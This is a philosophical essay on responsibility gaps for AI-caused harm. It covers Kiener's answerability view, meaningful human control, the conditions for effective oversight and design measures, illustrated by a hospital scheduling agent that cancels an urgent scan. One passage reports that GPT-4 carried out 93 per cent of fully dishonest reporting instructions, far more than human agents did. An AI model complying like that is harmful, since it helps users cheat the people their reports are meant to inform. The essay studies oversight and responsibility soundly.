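In the second version, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up. If it had not, a malfunction in a backup safety system that Carol designed would have. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome before another can. Kiener thinks only Dan is answerable for the crash, because Carol can truthfully say that her system did not cause it. He compares her to Harry Frankfurt's hypothetical neuroscientist, who is ready to interfere with a man's brain but never needs to, because the man does what the neuroscientist wants on his own.

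A family that learned about Carol's backup system would still want to hear from her, because she had put a dangerous device in the car. Kiener can allow for this, since he accepts that the neuroscientist may be responsible for other things, such as lying in wait. Carol could similarly have to answer for the faulty system, but she would have to explain only the danger, not the death. So two engineers who make the same mistake may owe very different explanations, depending on whether somebody else's mistake takes effect first.

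The third version is joint causation, in which each contribution is necessary but neither is enough alone. Carol's software makes the car go faster when its sensors detect clear conditions, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Kiener thinks most harm from AI has this structure, and that Carol and Dan are both answerable here too. But Dan is not a very good example of a faultless person, since he bought those tyres and trusted the car to cope.

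The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that responsibility is proportionate to a person's causal contribution, because she thinks people are responsible only for the part of an outcome that they cause. Kiener replies that she confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing it. If two assassins' bullets kill a man only in combination, each assassin has partly caused his death, but neither has caused part of it, because a death has no parts.

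Kiener still holds that responsibility depends on contribution, but admits that contribution is hard to measure. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol and Dan each contribute less in the fog than in the first version, where either contribution was enough. If it means making a difference, they each contribute more in the fog, because both contributions were necessary for the crash. Kiener doesn't have to choose between these theories to decide who is answerable, since a person either owes an answer or does not. A larger contribution may strengthen a person's obligation, or make it right for the victim to approach that person first.

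The choice of a theory of causation matters more in the first version. Neither Carol nor Dan made a difference to whether the car crashed, because the other's contribution would have been enough. On a simple theory that equates causing with making a difference, neither caused the crash, so neither would meet Kiener's condition and the gap might return. Kiener avoids this by counting both as causes. That seems right, because the simple theory also implies that neither of the two assassins killed the victim.

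### Who had to guard against the harm

The other half of Kiener's condition concerns obligations. He assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system must guard against the risks normally associated with it, and that each role adds more specific obligations. For a self-driving car, for example, testers must try unusual situations, interface designers must make the warnings clear, and users must stay alert enough to take over. Even the company's executives must not let commercial goals crowd out safety. When such a car kills someone, many of these people will have contributed to the accident, and all of them had an obligation to guard against accidents of that kind.

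The cancelled scan looks like a case of joint causation. The developer determined how the agent recognises duplicates, the manager let it cancel bookings without approval, and the clinician's request started the comparison. Each had some obligation to guard against patients missing urgent scans. On Kiener's later view, all three owed the patient an answer from the moment the harm occurred.

Other people may also be answerable. Suppose a family doctor had made the older, routine request a month earlier. Without it, the agent would have had nothing to mistake the urgent request for, and family doctors also have to guard against their patients missing scans. Yet it would be strange if the patient could demand that this doctor answer for the injury. Kiener could reply that the doctor's obligation covered only her own requests, or that she is answerable but can give her answer in one sentence.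 Either reply is possible, and the choice between them depends largely on how we describe each person's obligation.

A similar problem arises in describing the harm. In one of Kiener's examples, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. If the relevant type of harm is injury to a child, Amazon's engineers surely had to guard against it. But if the type is a voice assistant suggesting a dangerous dare, it is less obvious that anyone had to guard against it before the first incident. Matthias's argument about the lift raised the same difficulty. Kiener gives no rule for deciding how broad a type should be, although broad ones suit his conclusion.

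Even broad types may not cover every case. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, which also denies that AI necessarily creates gaps, concedes that one may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. It is hard to see how anyone could be obliged to guard against a kind of harm that nobody could foresee. Under Kiener's condition, it is therefore easiest to identify responsible people after familiar accidents, such as collisions and wrong diagnoses, and there may be nobody responsible after a novel one.

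### Too many people to ask

Kiener calls the result responsibility abundance. It provides the responsible people we lack in a responsibility gap, but creates a dilemma in which "we cannot use what we have". If a great many people are answerable, nobody has the means to hold all of them answerable in practice, yet choosing a few would be arbitrary and unjust to those few.

He thinks this is a more useful way to state the problem. Writers on responsibility gaps often fail to explain why the gaps are so bad. With the dilemma, people can look for either a practical way of getting answers from many people or a fair way of choosing among them.

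The dilemma is more serious in some cases than in others. The patient could easily question three people at one hospital, but a family whose child dies in a crash could not question every engineer, tester, supplier and regulator involved with the car. Organisations might help, since Kiener (2023) included collectives among the responsible agents in a talk on the same theme. A company could answer on behalf of its engineers, but the family would then hear from a spokesperson rather than from anyone who had worked on the car.

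Kiener doesn't say much about why it would be unjust to single people out, and the injustice is less clear with answerability than with punishment. If a court imprisons one of ten equally guilty people and lets the others go, the one imprisoned can complain of unfair treatment. But if three friends each owe me money, I don't wrong one of them by asking her first. Likewise, the patient seems free to start with the manager. Kiener himself allows victims to approach the most responsible person first, so the choice need not be arbitrary.

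*Closing the Responsibility Gap* (2025) recommends allocating responsibility according to people's prior control and how much they expected to benefit personally. The proposal is for cases in which nobody seems to be responsible, but it could also offer another fair way to choose among several people who are. In the hospital case, it would assign more responsibility to the developer if they earned money from the agent, and less to the clinician. It might also assign less to the manager, who may have gained nothing personally, even though she is best able to explain the hospital's decision.

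Injustice is a more realistic worry when the chosen person has to do more than answer questions. If newspapers name only the clinician, or the patient's relatives write to her every week, she alone bears a burden that several people ought to share. Questioning her once might not wrong her, but she could reasonably object to being questioned repeatedly.

### What a declaration would now do

Kiener thinks the strongest objection to his 2022 proposal, and to Enoch's similar one, is that responsibility cannot arise from nothing. If the manager was not responsible for the cancelled scan, saying "I hereby make myself responsible" cannot make her so. Kiener can now reply that the manager was answerable all along, as were the developer and the clinician, so her statement does not need to create responsibility. By taking responsibility, she permits others to hold her answerable without treating her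 unjustly, because she volunteered and was not singled out.

This makes taking responsibility more like consent, which removes an objection, than like promising, on which Kiener modelled the power to take responsibility in 2022. Kiener's 2025 book also draws on the law on states waiving their immunity. A foreign state can often prevent a court from hearing a claim against it. If it waives its immunity, the court can hear the claim, but any debt the state owes existed before the waiver.

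The new account removes some difficulties in the 2022 account. It explains why an engineer at another company cannot take responsibility for the cancelled scan. She did not contribute to the harm, so she has no answerability that others could use. It also explains how the manager's apology could be fitting, which was hard to see on the earlier account. If the manager was already answerable for the cancellation, she has something to apologise for, even though she was not at fault.

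But the manager's declaration now achieves less, because the patient already had a right to an answer from her. It only makes that right easier to exercise fairly, and does not satisfy the answerability interest that was supposed to justify the power. If the patient could fairly have started with the manager anyway, as seems likely when only three people are involved, her permission adds little, though she may still reassure the patient that she will cooperate. The power would matter more after the car crash, where a volunteer could save the family from having to choose among hundreds of people.

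Kiener thus accepts the main conclusion of those who deny that there is a gap, at least for harms that meet his condition. He concedes less to those who think responsibility cannot come from nothing, claiming only that the idea of taking responsibility can be made acceptable to them. In a talk in May 2022, two months before the paper on closing the gap appeared, he was already arguing that the lorry driver is genuinely responsible for the accident. The paper itself assumed gaps only for the sake of argument, so he did not simply change his mind after 2022.

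Still, the two accounts cannot both be true of the same harm. Kiener earlier denied that involvement alone makes someone responsible, but on the later view it is enough when it includes a causal contribution and an obligation to guard against the harm. In 2022 he suggested that people who deny gaps could treat taking responsibility as a transfer, but this also does not fit the later view very well. If the manager took over the developer's responsibility, the developer would presumably have less, which Zimmerman's point about the pie rules out. Permission avoids this problem because the developer remains as answerable as before.

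The accounts can be combined if they apply to different harms. Where people have contributed to a harm they had to guard against, a declaration permits others to hold one of them answerable. Where nobody meets that condition, perhaps because the harm was of an entirely new kind, a declaration might still create answerability in the way Kiener described in 2022. His book seems to leave room for both accounts, since it follows a chapter on abundance with one called "Closing AI's Responsibility Gap at Will". The objection that responsibility cannot come from nothing would then apply in full to the second group of harms, the only ones that leave a real gap.

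### Shoemaker's denial

David Shoemaker, who thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, says that the lorry driver is not answerable. As Kiener describes his view, a harm reflects someone's judgement if they still endorse their reason for acting despite the harm, or if it makes sense for them to review how they decided and change it to prevent similar incidents. The driver had no reason he could endorse for hitting a pedestrian, and he was already driving as carefully as anyone could.

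The hospital manager is in a different position. She may still endorse her reason for using the agent, but it also makes sense for her to review her decision and require a clinician's approval for urgent cancellations from now on. So she might pass Shoemaker's test as Kiener describes it, although she did nothing wrong. Shoemaker could reply that she would be responding to new information, not correcting a poor judgement. But the people who run AI systems can nearly always learn something from an accident, which makes them easier to question than the driver.

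Part of this dispute may be about the word "answerable". Shoemaker could agree that the driver ought to speak to the parents and call this decency, respect or kindness. *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), another article by Kiener, treats the driver's case as a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true, and offers strict answerability as the solution. It also responds to the objection that the phrase is contradictory. The phrase would be contradictory if being answerable meant being at fault, but people often have to explain themselves before anybody knows whether they did something wrong.

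Kiener also replies to critics who doubt that strict answerability is a kind of responsibility. He argues that a gap exists only where responsibility is needed, so these critics have to explain what more is needed once people have a workable and fair practice of answering to one another for faultless harm. The strength of this reply depends largely on whether victims also need somebody to blame.

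### Answers from everyone

Another worry is that being answerable means little if almost everyone is answerable. Suppose the family of someone killed by a self-driving car receives forty letters, each saying that the writer did their best and is very sorry. After the first few, the letters might seem impersonal rather than a form of recognition.

Kiener would deny that the number of writers makes any one letter less important. Each person owes a full answer, however small their contribution, and would show disrespect by walking away. He also holds that people have to answer when asked, so the family need not read forty letters it never asked for. This reduces the worry but doesn't remove it. A right to question somebody is useful only if that person has something to say, and most of the forty would know very little about why the car crashed.

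Johnson divides the task in a more practical way. After an accident, investigators ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions were clear and whether the users followed them. Each group accounts for its own contribution. Their answers differ, and together they may explain the accident. Kiener could agree that each person should talk about their own contribution, but insist that the conversation is still about the death. An interface designer would explain to a bereaved family how the warning light worked, and would do so as somebody who had a part in their loss.

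Even so, an obligation to answer is easy to neglect when many people share it. The patient with three people to question will notice if one refuses, but a family owed answers by hundreds of people may never learn most of their names, and those people may never learn that they owe an answer.

### Fact or practice

Some of the disagreement about gaps comes from an older dispute about what responsibility is. Philosophers once commonly assumed that we can rightly hold people responsible only if they already are. P. F. Strawson reversed this order in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", arguing that people are responsible because of our practice of holding one another responsible through attitudes such as resentment. Oimann and Tollon argue that writers on AI have been repeating this dispute without recognising it, and have often talked past one another as a result.

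Sparrow and Himmelreich both treat responsibility as a fact that depends on capacities such as control, but disagree about whether commanders have enough control. Tigard starts from our practices of holding people responsible and asks how they can adapt to new machines. Oimann and Tollon examined seven authors and found none who starts from practice and also believes in gaps. They think such a position is very unlikely, because anyone who regards responsibility as adaptable will see a gap as a practical problem to work through. But the position doesn't seem impossible. Our practices include standards for whom it is fitting to resent. A new machine might cause harms for which nobody meets those standards, even though people still want someone to hold responsible, and there would then be a gap until the practices changed.

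The main difficulty for views based on practice is that practices can be mistaken. Young children would not become morally responsible if most people began holding them responsible. Defenders of these views usually reply that the attitudes involved in holding someone responsible must also be fitting, but it is then hard to explain what makes them fitting without mentioning the capacities that children lack. Oimann and Tollon suggest that Michael McKenna's theory could help the two sides talk to each other, because he thinks being responsible and holding responsible depend on one another.

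In Kiener's later view, the lorry driver is answerable whether or not the parents ever ask him anything, and even if most philosophers deny it. This makes his answerability look like a fact. Yet Kiener also hopes his account will encourage a more "constructivist" approach, in which people can take and negotiate some forms of responsibility as well as discover them.

The dispute affects how much a declaration can do. Someone who thinks responsibility is a fact about control and knowledge has good reason to doubt that the manager can change it by declaring herself responsible, but could still accept that her declaration changes what the patient may fairly ask of her. Someone who starts from the practice of holding people responsible can say that a declaration could make a person answerable who was not before, if patients and staff came to treat such declarations as binding and it was fitting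 for them to do so.

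## Control over AI systems and what designers can secure

If responsibility depends on control and knowledge, designers might be able to give somebody enough of both before any harm occurs, so that the patient would not have to wait for a volunteer. How hard this is depends on how much control responsibility requires. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, distinguishes strong control, which must be full and direct, from weak control, which can be partial or indirect. Matthias seems to assume that responsibility requires strong control when he denies that anyone has enough control over a learning machine. Khomkhunsorn argues that weak control is enough for blame. But almost everyone connected with a system has some indirect influence on it, including the finance director who approved its budget, so we still need to know what kind of influence counts.

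### Guidance control

Much of the work on this question borrows from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control". They focused on the process that leads a person to act, which they called a mechanism, rather than on how many options the person had. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a person has guidance control if the mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own.

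A mechanism is moderately responsive if a person using it would recognise strong reasons to act differently, and act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of situations. Someone with agoraphobia may recognise that he ought to go out to help a stranger in the street, yet find it almost impossible to leave the house. He lacks guidance control because his phobia stops him from acting on the reason he recognises.

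The other situations are only a test of the mechanism, and the person doesn't need to be able to bring them about. In Frankfurt's example, a man can't act differently because a neuroscientist would interfere with his brain to prevent it, though the neuroscientist never needs to. The man still has guidance control, because his own deliberation produced the action and would have responded to good reasons against it. Guidance control is therefore easier to have than the control Matthias describes, which includes real alternatives.

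A person owns a mechanism if they have taken responsibility for it, though Kiener means something different by "taking responsibility". The person must see that their choices affect the world and that others may therefore react morally to them, and must have appropriate evidence for both beliefs. A brainwashed person does not own the mechanism in this sense. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter does own it, because they know that the result is random and cannot blame the coin. A manager who hands bookings to an agent she knows is fallible is in a similar position, except that the agent was the best scheduler she had, while tossing a coin is a bad way to settle important matters.

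### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza were interested in what goes on inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to machines by treating them as part of the mechanism through which people act. Governments and campaigners were already calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without a detailed account of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

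Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose a soldier uses a sensor to check for children near a target. The sensor tracks the facts if it would report children when, and only when, they were there. The weapon must also track the soldier's moral reasons, so that its behaviour changes if they do.

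Good test results do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The scheduling agent might have a similar defect if it finds duplicates by comparing only the patient and the part of the body, not the urgency. It would do well in a trial if most second requests for the same scan were true duplicates, but it would fail whenever a patient's condition had worsened between requests, which is when a cancellation does the most damage. The developer could find this defect by testing pairs of requests that differ only in urgency, whereas an average error rate would hide it.

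A system can track reasons other than its user's. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the traffic rules even if its owner is in a hurry. The reasons can also be bad ones. If a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is culpable. The condition also leaves open what a system should do when reasons conflict. There are reasons for the scheduling agent both to keep a doubtful request and to free the slot for somebody else, and Kozlovski points out that writers on meaningful human control have said little about how to weigh such reasons against each other.

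Tracing connects the system's behaviour to a person. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. With an autonomous system, responsibility may trace back to someone other than the person using it at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects.

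The same person has to meet both parts of this condition. In their example, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept this but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one part, so there is a responsibility gap. The same could happen in the hospital if the developer knew that the agent sometimes overlooked urgency but expected the staff to notice, while the manager expected to answer for the agent but thought it never overlooked urgency. Either better training for the manager or a frank conversation between the two would close that gap.

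Users also have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Van den Hoven gives the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. The pilot normally defers to it in a split-second emergency, so he should find out before take-off whether he can override it. Designers in turn have to make such checks reasonably easy. The hospital's booking system did badly here because the confirmation it sent the clinician gave no hint that the agent might cancel the scan overnight.

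Even a system that meets both conditions can injure someone without anybody being at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tracking needs a threshold of reliability, since no system responds correctly every time. Suppose the agent recognises urgency in all but one case in ten thousand, and the manager understands this and expects people to question her about it. If the patient's scan was that one case, the manager had meaningful control of the system and may still have done nothing wrong. Tracing would ensure that somebody understood the system well enough to give the patient a useful answer, but it wouldn't make that person blameworthy.

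### What an overseer needs

The European Union's AI Act expects people to be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer can do this only if she has four things:

- Causal power: she can really change what the system does or what results from it.
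- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

A person overseeing an AI system has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option" if her stop button doesn't work or if nobody at her workplace acts on her objections. She may lose self-control through lack of sleep, or because supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Someone with racist views who oversees university admissions might meet every requirement for oversight except fitting intentions, and could use the position to make the results worse.

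In their view, a person is morally responsible if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An overseer who knows that harm is coming, can stop it and wants to stop it will normally do so. If the harm happens anyway, she probably lacked one of these four conditions. If she lacked fitting intentions, she may be to blame. But if she lacked power, knowledge or self-control, she was not responsible, unless the lack was her own fault. So good oversight mostly helps by preventing harm. When it fails, the overseer will often have an excuse, and appointing her will not have closed the responsibility gap.

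Designers have less influence over overseers' intentions than over the interface they use. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research into what makes work satisfying, suggests that overseers are more likely to have suitable intentions if the job is motivating. Sterz and colleagues think that requiring overseers to explain their decisions could make them feel accountable and pay closer attention, but if they have to file a report every time they overrule the system, they may let a bad decision stand.

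### Gaps in control

Some philosophers think designers should stop worrying about responsibility gaps. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are none, because some harms are blameless accidents and somebody, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator, is indirectly to blame for the rest. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the concept incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what a machine did but no human can be blamed, and they argue that blame is not fitting for a machine that can't respond to moral considerations. They accuse Sparrow of an "anthropomorphic mistake" because he supports his case by noting that a human pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would face charges. In their view, such a machine is more like a young child, whom nobody blames.

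This reply answers anyone who thinks the machine deserves blame. But Sparrow's demand for a responsible person comes from the people killed and their relatives, and it remains even if the aircraft resembles a child. If a real child bombed a column of soldiers, people would want to know which adult was responsible.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control that it should have or imitate. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home safely, because he exposed other people to an unacceptable risk. A sober driver who hits someone because the sun dazzled her may have had no control gap. Those who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps. If they fail and the machine does harm, they are indirectly to blame.

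This gives designers something to look for before anyone is hurt. But they need to know which risks are acceptable, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain acceptable risk partly by saying that it includes blameless accidents. If blame depends on whether a risk was acceptable, we can't use blame to determine whether it was. They do say that machines may have to meet a higher standard than people. So it isn't enough that the scheduling agent lost fewer bookings than the human schedulers did, particularly if its mistakes mainly affect patients whose condition is getting worse.

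They list four ways to close a control gap. One is to turn the machine into a moral agent, which no one knows how to do, and another is meaningful human control. The other two are to put safety barriers around the machine and to restrict where and how people may use it. Both reduce the risk, and with it the amount of control the system needs.

### Narrower tasks

Restricting the task is often the simplest of these. Regulators can keep drones away from built-up areas, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated vehicles their own lanes if they can't interact safely with cyclists. The hospital could let the agent cancel routine requests but give it no power over urgent ones. It could also hold every cancelled slot open until a staff member had looked at the list the next morning. Engineers would call that a reactive barrier, because it limits the damage after a mistake.

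A narrower task mainly helps the manager meet the epistemic condition, since she has fewer possible outcomes to foresee. It also gives her some control, because she has ruled out certain outcomes in advance. But it gives nobody control over what the agent does within the limits she has set.

The restriction on urgent requests would probably have saved the patient's scan, and its drawbacks are modest. Some true duplicates would stay on the list and take up slots that other patients could have used. A request could still be lost if a clinician forgot to mark it as urgent, but the loss would then involve an ordinary human mistake. Narrowing the task is harder when an agent is used because the work is varied. A hospital can list what it wants a scheduler to do, but a company that asks an agent to investigate why its sales are falling cannot say beforehand which files the agent will need.

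### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve an action before it happens can satisfy both conditions. The approver has causal power because the action can't happen without her agreement, and she has knowledge if the system shows her the relevant information. But approval takes time, and people usually use the agent to save time. If the agent proposed 300 cancellations a day and a clinician needed two minutes to check each one, she would spend ten hours a day checking. If only 15 of the 300 concerned urgent requests and she checked only those, she would need half an hour.

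Checking only some cases therefore keeps most of the benefit if those cases are well chosen. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique in which a system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, having people choose from such sets made the combined decisions more accurate. But the scheduling agent was presumably confident that the patient's request was a duplicate, so a rule based on its confidence might have sent nothing to the clinician. Selecting cases by the urgency mark that the clinician herself had entered would be safer.

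Approving each step an agent takes requires more human time as tasks get longer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Someone who followed every step of an eight-hour task might spend a full working day on it, and could almost have done the work alone. Yet a model with an eight-hour time horizon would still fail at half of the tasks of that length, so somebody has to check its work. A sensible compromise is to review the finished work and stop the agent for approval only before steps that would be hard to undo.

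Overseers also have to recognise mistakes, and Sterz and colleagues found mixed evidence that they do. In some studies, operators identified the errors of automated systems. In others, they relied on the system and stopped looking for information themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. This is most likely with a system that usually works well, because it is then reasonable to attend to something else. Training people on examples of the system's errors can help them spot later ones. Asking them for their own judgement before they see the machine's can also help, because seeing the machine's answer makes people notice the facts that support it. A clinician who first sees "duplicate, cancel?" may look mainly for similarities between the two requests.

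*Don't blame me* (2026) examined overseers' sense of responsibility in an experiment where participants oversaw drones, some with no meaningful choice about what to do. After a crash, those participants felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash than participants who had a choice. This suggests that people notice when they have no meaningful choice, though the experiment does not show how often overseers prevent crashes. If the aim of oversight is to prevent unethical outcomes, the paper recommends giving overseers both the information they need and a real opportunity to step in. It treats both as less important where the human is there mainly to improve performance.

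### Overseers who absorb the blame

People outside the system may not notice when an overseer has little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. In a car, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers, but here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

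The clinician who has to approve 300 cancellations a day could easily end up in this position. After the patient's injury, the hospital could show that she had clicked "approve". She would seem to have had causal power, but with two or three seconds for each case, she would have had very little epistemic access. Blaming her would be unfair, and it would protect the arrangement that caused the injury, because the hospital could replace her and change nothing else.

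This is a good objection to nominal approval, but not to approval in general. If the clinician has half an hour for 15 cases and sees the two requests side by side, but approves the cancellation without reading them, she has been careless and the patient can fairly blame her. The hospital could find out which situation it has created by adding a few requests that obviously should not be cancelled and counting how many of those cancellations the clinicians reject. It should do this before relying on their approval, and tell them about the test afterwards.

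Somebody may still be responsible when the approval is only nominal. A manager does something wrong if they know that nobody could check 300 cancellations properly but assign the job anyway so that there will be a name on the form. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that the clinician has an excuse because of what the manager did. On this view, moral crumple zones are cases of misplaced blame, which people can correct by looking at who designed the job. Responsibility is harder to assign when the manager honestly believed that the clinicians had enough time.

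### Records and agent identity

Investigators can place blame more accurately if they know what happened. A log could show when the agent cancelled the scan, which two requests it compared and who had given it permission to cancel bookings. An agent identity is a label that the hospital's systems attach to everything an agent does, together with the name of the person or department it works for. Without one, if the agent used the clinician's account, the log might make it look as if she had cancelled the scan herself.

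Records help with the epistemic condition, mostly after the harm has occurred. A perfect log of the night's events wouldn't have given anyone the power to stop them, though it would help with the problem of many hands, where a responsible person exists but is hard to find. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes dividing responsibility gaps into epistemic gaps and misalignments of control, and a log is much more useful against epistemic gaps.

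A record can support control if somebody sees it in time. If the booking system had messaged the clinician as soon as it logged the cancellation, she could have restored the scan that night or early the next morning. The hospital would have to send such messages sparingly, because a clinician who gets one for every schedule change will soon stop opening them.

Records of how people designed a system can also matter. Mao and colleagues propose a method that produces a table linking each requirement for human oversight to the responsibility gap it addresses, and to the system behaviour and human role that create that gap. If the hospital had kept such a table, the manager could show the patient why she had thought a weekly sample was enough. She would also be less able to claim afterwards that nobody had considered the problem, which may discourage some managers from keeping a table.

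### Explanations and where they direct blame

An explanation gives the reasons for what a system did or proposes to do. If the clinician sees before a cancellation that the agent has treated two requests as duplicates because they concern the same part of the spine, she can recognise the mistake and stop the cancellation. The same explanation the next day would give her no control, although it would give the patient part of an answer.

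Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, think that explanations can also misdirect blame. They mean post-hoc explanations, which a system or a separate program produces after a decision, not models simple enough for people to follow every step. Earlier studies had found that people already blame algorithms for harm, for example a program that makes bail decisions about as much as a human judge. Lima and colleagues argue that a system that seems to give reasons will look even more like a proper target for blame, drawing attention away from the company that built it.

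They also worry about the people subject to the decisions, whom they call "patients" even when they aren't ill. A common kind of explanation describes what would have changed the result, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned more. This can suggest that the applicant had control over the outcome and so bears some responsibility for it, when the applicant could do little about it. In the hospital, an explanation might be that the agent would have kept the booking if the request had included the words "new symptoms". That may be true and might help the next clinician, but it also makes the injury look like the fault of whoever wrote the request, although nobody had told her that those words mattered.

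Lima and colleagues fear that designers could deliberately use this effect to turn patients or algorithms into scapegoats. Their argument is mostly about what might happen, and it doesn't show that people would be better off without explanations. An explanation could avoid some of the danger by also including human decisions, such as the developer's choice to compare body parts and the manager's choice to let the agent act without approval. Lima and colleagues prefer models that people can understand directly, and regulation that stops designers from escaping responsibility.

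### Risk levels that users set

Some decisions about an AI agent concern how much risk it should take. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of two people who both prefer a fashionable restaurant that takes no bookings to a mediocre one that does. They agree on how good each restaurant is and that they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table at the better one. One of them takes the chance and the other books the mediocre restaurant, because they have different attitudes to risk. An AI assistant that had only their preferences and the odds would not have enough information to choose for them.

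The usual standard for such choices is expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose cancelling a true duplicate is worth 1 unit, because another patient gets the slot, and cancelling a scan somebody urgently needs is worth −500. If *p* is the probability that a request is a duplicate, the expected utility of cancelling it is *p* − 500(1 − *p*). This is positive only if *p* exceeds 500/501, or about 99.8 per cent. A risk-averse agent would require a higher probability.

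If the developer chooses the figure of 500 without telling anyone, the manager cannot know what she is accepting. If she chooses it herself, and the system shows her that it will cancel a request whenever it estimates the chance of a mistake at below about 1 in 500, she has some control over the policy and knows roughly what it involves, but no more control over any particular cancellation. The setting is also only as good as the agent's estimates, and an agent that overlooks urgency could put the chance that a cancellation is right at 99.9 per cent when it is wrong.

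Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between agents that act as a user's proxy, which should copy the user's attitude to risk, and agents that are more like off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude to risk developers should set or tightly limit. A proxy seems right for choosing a restaurant, because the risk falls on the user. The hospital manager would be choosing risks for other people, so it would be better for the developer to set a minimum level of caution and let her raise it, though this gives her less control than a free choice would.

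### How an interface can encourage cheating

A setting that users control can also help them avoid thinking about what they are asking for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025) with a task in which people roll a die in private and report the result. Participants earned one cent for each point they reported over ten rolls, so they could earn more by lying.

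In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported die rolls themselves, and the other three delegated the reports to a machine. Of these three, one group wrote rules for what the machine should report for each number. Another chose whether to train the machine on honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest examples. The third turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, let those in the delegation groups choose whether to use the machine, and about half did.

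| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Writing explicit rules | about 75% |
| Choosing training examples | about 50% |
| Setting a goal on a dial | about 15% |

The results were nearly the same in both studies. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has plainly told a machine to lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that between a third and a half of the people using the dial cheated as much as they could, so the cheating was not limited to settings in the middle of the dial, which might be too vague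 to count.

In later studies, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. In the die task, they did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, and in a second task, about declaring income for tax, the difference was small. But human agents carried out only 42 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions in the die task, even though they earned a bonus for compliance, while GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. In the tax task, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The researchers then added warnings to the instructions given to four models. An explicit ban on misreporting that named the task and came at the end of the user's message worked better than a general reminder about honesty. However, such a ban would have to be written for each task, which is hardly practical.

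The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may comply at different rates. The dial results depend much less on the model, because they measure what people chose before any machine acted. The stakes were only a few cents. A hospital manager would risk more, but she also has more to gain from a shorter waiting list, so she could be just as tempted to leave the method to the machine.

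If she had turned a dial from "keep every booking" towards "clear the backlog", and the agent had started cancelling doubtful requests, she could truthfully say that she never told it to cancel an urgent scan. That would not excuse her if she could easily have found out what the setting did. So someone may still be responsible when an interface is vague, but the vagueness makes it easier for people to do blameworthy things and harder for others to prove their blame afterwards. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that help people claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions, and always giving people the option not to delegate. Before the manager confirmed her choice, the hospital's dial could show her which of last month's requests each setting would have cancelled, with the urgent ones at the top.

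## Designing group decisions so that someone is always responsible

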